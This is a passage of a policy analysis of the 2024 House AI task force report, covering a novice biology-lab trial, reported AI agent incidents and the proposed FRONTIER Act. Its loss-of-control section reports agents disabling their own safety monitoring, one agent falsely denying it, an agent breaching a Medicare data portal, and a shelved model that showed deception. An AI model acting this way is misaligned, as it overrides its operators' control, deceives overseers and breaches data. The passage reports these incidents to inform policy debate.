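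Others who liked the report read it differently from Chilson. Thierer said in the podcast that there was "a lot left ambiguous" about the task force's position on AI safety. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *House task force seeks regulations that protect AI innovation* credits the members with acknowledging genuine security concerns and choosing narrow safeguards. That better describes their treatment of weapons, where they asked for an investigation.

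CAIP's charge of neglect is easier to defend than Chilson's claim of rejection, because CAIP only has to show that the members left out something important. The omission still affected the next Congress in some of the ways a rejection would have. Six committees received an assignment on weapons, but none received one on loss of control.

Obernolte later joined Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, in proposing a bill to require outside verification of the most powerful models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The bill suggests that he had not permanently ruled out binding rules for frontier models, but it is weak evidence of what he believed when he led the task force, because he may have changed his mind after 2024.

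## Where the readings part and what the evidence since 2024 shows

Much of the argument over the task force report concerned things nobody had measured in 2024. Safety advocates and their opponents were guessing how much AI would help a weapons maker, whether AI systems would get out of control, and whether Congress would keep improving its rules. There is now some evidence on each point, and neither side has been right on all three.

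### Do physical obstacles hold back weapons makers?

The task force thought the hardest part of making a weapon was the physical work, while the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) thought good coaching from an AI could help people get through it. RAND's experiment could not settle this disagreement because its teams only wrote plans.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, moved the test into a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked independently for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Staff set the goals but gave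 no instructions, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) did so, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.76).

This result favours the task force, but it is very weak evidence because only nine of the 153 people succeeded. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. The work proved much harder than they expected, which is some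 evidence for the task force's view.

The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others (p = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Even a modest effect of 1.4 could matter a lot if it applied to mass-casualty weapons.

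The trial did not test access to materials, the barrier the task force most wanted to strengthen. Participants had a stocked laboratory, and the researchers deliberately left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up. Most of the novices therefore failed for lack of skill, which is a less reliable barrier than a lack of materials because a better AI might teach the skill.

The 2025 models were not very good at teaching. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task. The companies' safety filters cannot explain the poor result, because the researchers used versions with the filters switched off. But later models may make fewer mistakes, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

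Anthropic's own judgements suggest that the models have become more capable since. The company has two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds and a higher one for novel kinds. In September, *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

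These judgements are compatible with the trial, because Anthropic was deciding how dangerous to assume its newer models are, while Hong and colleagues counted how many novices succeeded with older ones. The task force's advice covered only information available without AI, so it doesn't extend to the higher threshold, which is for novel weapons.

A larger trial with current models could settle much of this, especially if it ran longer and included people with some training. Someone would have to repeat it as the models improved.

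Even if the task force was right about physical barriers, Congress has been slow to put them in place. Compulsory checks on orders for custom DNA would be the control closest to its advice. The Biden administration made such checks a condition of federal research funding in 2024, and President Trump ordered a revision of that policy in May 2025, but neither step required every supplier to run them. Congress had not passed a general requirement by the time the trial ended in August 2025.

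The co-chairs' later AI bills would not fill the gap. Obernolte and Lieu introduced the American Leadership in AI Act in April 2026 to carry out many of the task force's recommendations. *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office, lists AI standards, research and deepfakes among the bill's objectives, but not DNA orders. Obernolte's July bill on frontier models would regulate AI developers and the firms that check them, but not DNA suppliers.

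### Is loss of control still a theoretical concern?

The task force referred to "theoretical safety concerns", while CAIP wanted Congress to address the danger of AI agents escaping human control. Since then, AI companies have had to explain real incidents.

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

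Members of Congress noticed such incidents too. In July, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an advanced AI system had just broken out of "its own developer's testing environment" and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. Her statement appears in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office.

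Two cases OpenAI described on 20 October are more worrying than the Medicare breach, although they did less visible damage. Agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

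AI systems have now acted against their operators' wishes many times. None of these cases shows that operators were unable to reliably correct or stop the system, which loss of control would require, and none caused harm anywhere near the scale of mass casualties. The monitoring cases come closest to loss of control, because operators who can't trust their monitoring may not know when to step in.

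The number 19 is hard to interpret because it covers only what OpenAI noticed and chose to publish. Nobody can turn it into a rate without knowing how many tasks OpenAI's agents carried out, and a company that looks harder for misbehaviour will find more of it.

OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Opponents of new rules can fairly point out that the company stopped the release without being forced to. Safety advocates can reply that another company, or the same one under more pressure, might have gone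 ahead. The episode counts against waiting for harm before acting, because a test before release found a problem that users would otherwise have encountered.

AI systems that disobey and deceive their developers are therefore not "theoretical", although a catastrophe caused by one still is. Two kinds of evidence would help settle how worried to be. Outside testers could measure how often operators fail to notice or stop a system that is evading their control. Mandatory incident reports, combined with figures on how much companies use each model, would show whether the problem shrinks or grows as models become more capable.

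### Did incremental lawmaking deliver?

Supporters of the incremental approach expected Congress to pass narrow laws and improve them, while Jason Green-Lowe of CAIP complained that it only deliberated.

Congress did pass one narrow law quickly, the Take It Down Act of May 2025. The act criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including those made with AI. Several task force members had wanted quick action on this problem.

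Congress spent much of its effort on frontier models arguing about state law. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans later left a similar block out of the annual defence bill. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called the measure "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

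President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he still needed Congress. In a framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would let states keep general laws on fraud and child protection but stop them from regulating AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

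Some states legislated without waiting for Congress. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes. If the moratorium had passed, it would probably have blocked these laws without a federal replacement.

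Federal monitoring has grown, but it depends mainly on presidential decisions and company cooperation. ArcaMax reports that, shortly before June 2026, Trump ordered voluntary federal agency reviews of new frontier models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models.

The lack of a monitoring law is the clearest failure of the incremental approach so far. Such a law would have been a small step by anyone's standard, and it could have supplied the evidence the task force found lacking.

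Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described the main AI bills as still in committee. Two years after the task force reported, Congress had enacted no law on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

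Defenders of incremental regulation can reply that two years is a short time for Congress, but this reply is weaker because Congress did not use that time to set up a way to learn.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal came from Obernolte himself. On 4 June 2026 he and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). LawAI, a legal research group, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework but thought Congress should not pass it as written, partly because it displaced too much state law.

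Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four other members from both parties. Its duties increase with the size of the developer, as Representative Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
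| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk; pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Hire a licensed outside verifier to assess its safeguards continuously |

The bill covers what the task force left out. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

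None of the known agent incidents comes close to that level of harm, but some might still count as critical safety incidents, which developers would have to report. A forum essay, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that the bill makes loss of control reportable without any proof of harm, and reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. That reading is plausible, but the bill's list of definitions does not explain "loss of control", so regulators or courts might have to decide.

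The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also keeps the idea of marginal risk and fixes one of its weaknesses. It does not count information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could not excuse dangerous information by showing that an earlier AI model also gave it.

Other parts of the bill are less carefully drafted. Officials could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models could fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

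Developers would not need a licence to release a model, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds by other means.

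Anthropic had been circulating a weaker bill of its own, which Politico published in October. Under that draft, the outside evaluators would need no licence, and the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court before blocking a model. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

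### Where Obernolte and Lieu stand now

Obernolte now supports binding federal rules for frontier developers, which goes well beyond what the task force recommended. He said in July that the FRONTIER Act would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk". The bill still reflects his objection to a universal licence, since it licenses the verifiers instead of the developers. But it would also create a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so he has accepted some new bureaucracy for frontier models.

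He also still wants one national standard. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, and Representative Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children. That change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group, according to Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had praised the task force, was less satisfied. Its response, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), welcomed the revision but didn't endorse it as it stood.

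Lieu's position is less clear. The bill he sponsored with Obernolte in April relied on voluntary standards. In June he and two Democratic colleagues rejected Obernolte's draft, writing in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". He told reporters that "there's a lot of issues it does not cover", according to Legis1. He had also balked at its preemption of state law, according to *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not list him among the July bill's six sponsors. He seems to want a broader law with less preemption, but he has not rejected frontier rules as such.

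Lieu's party will have more say from January 2027, because Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate majority, wants to require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). If the new Congress passes a frontier law that builds on the FRONTIER Act, supporters of the incremental approach can say it worked, though slowly. If it passes only another preemption measure, or nothing, Green-Lowe's complaint will be hard to answer.

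Some senators also want a permanent body for this work, as Ami Bera did when the task force disbanded. In a letter dated 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote that the Senate "is acting too slowly" on AI and proposed a select committee with the power and resources to keep up (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).
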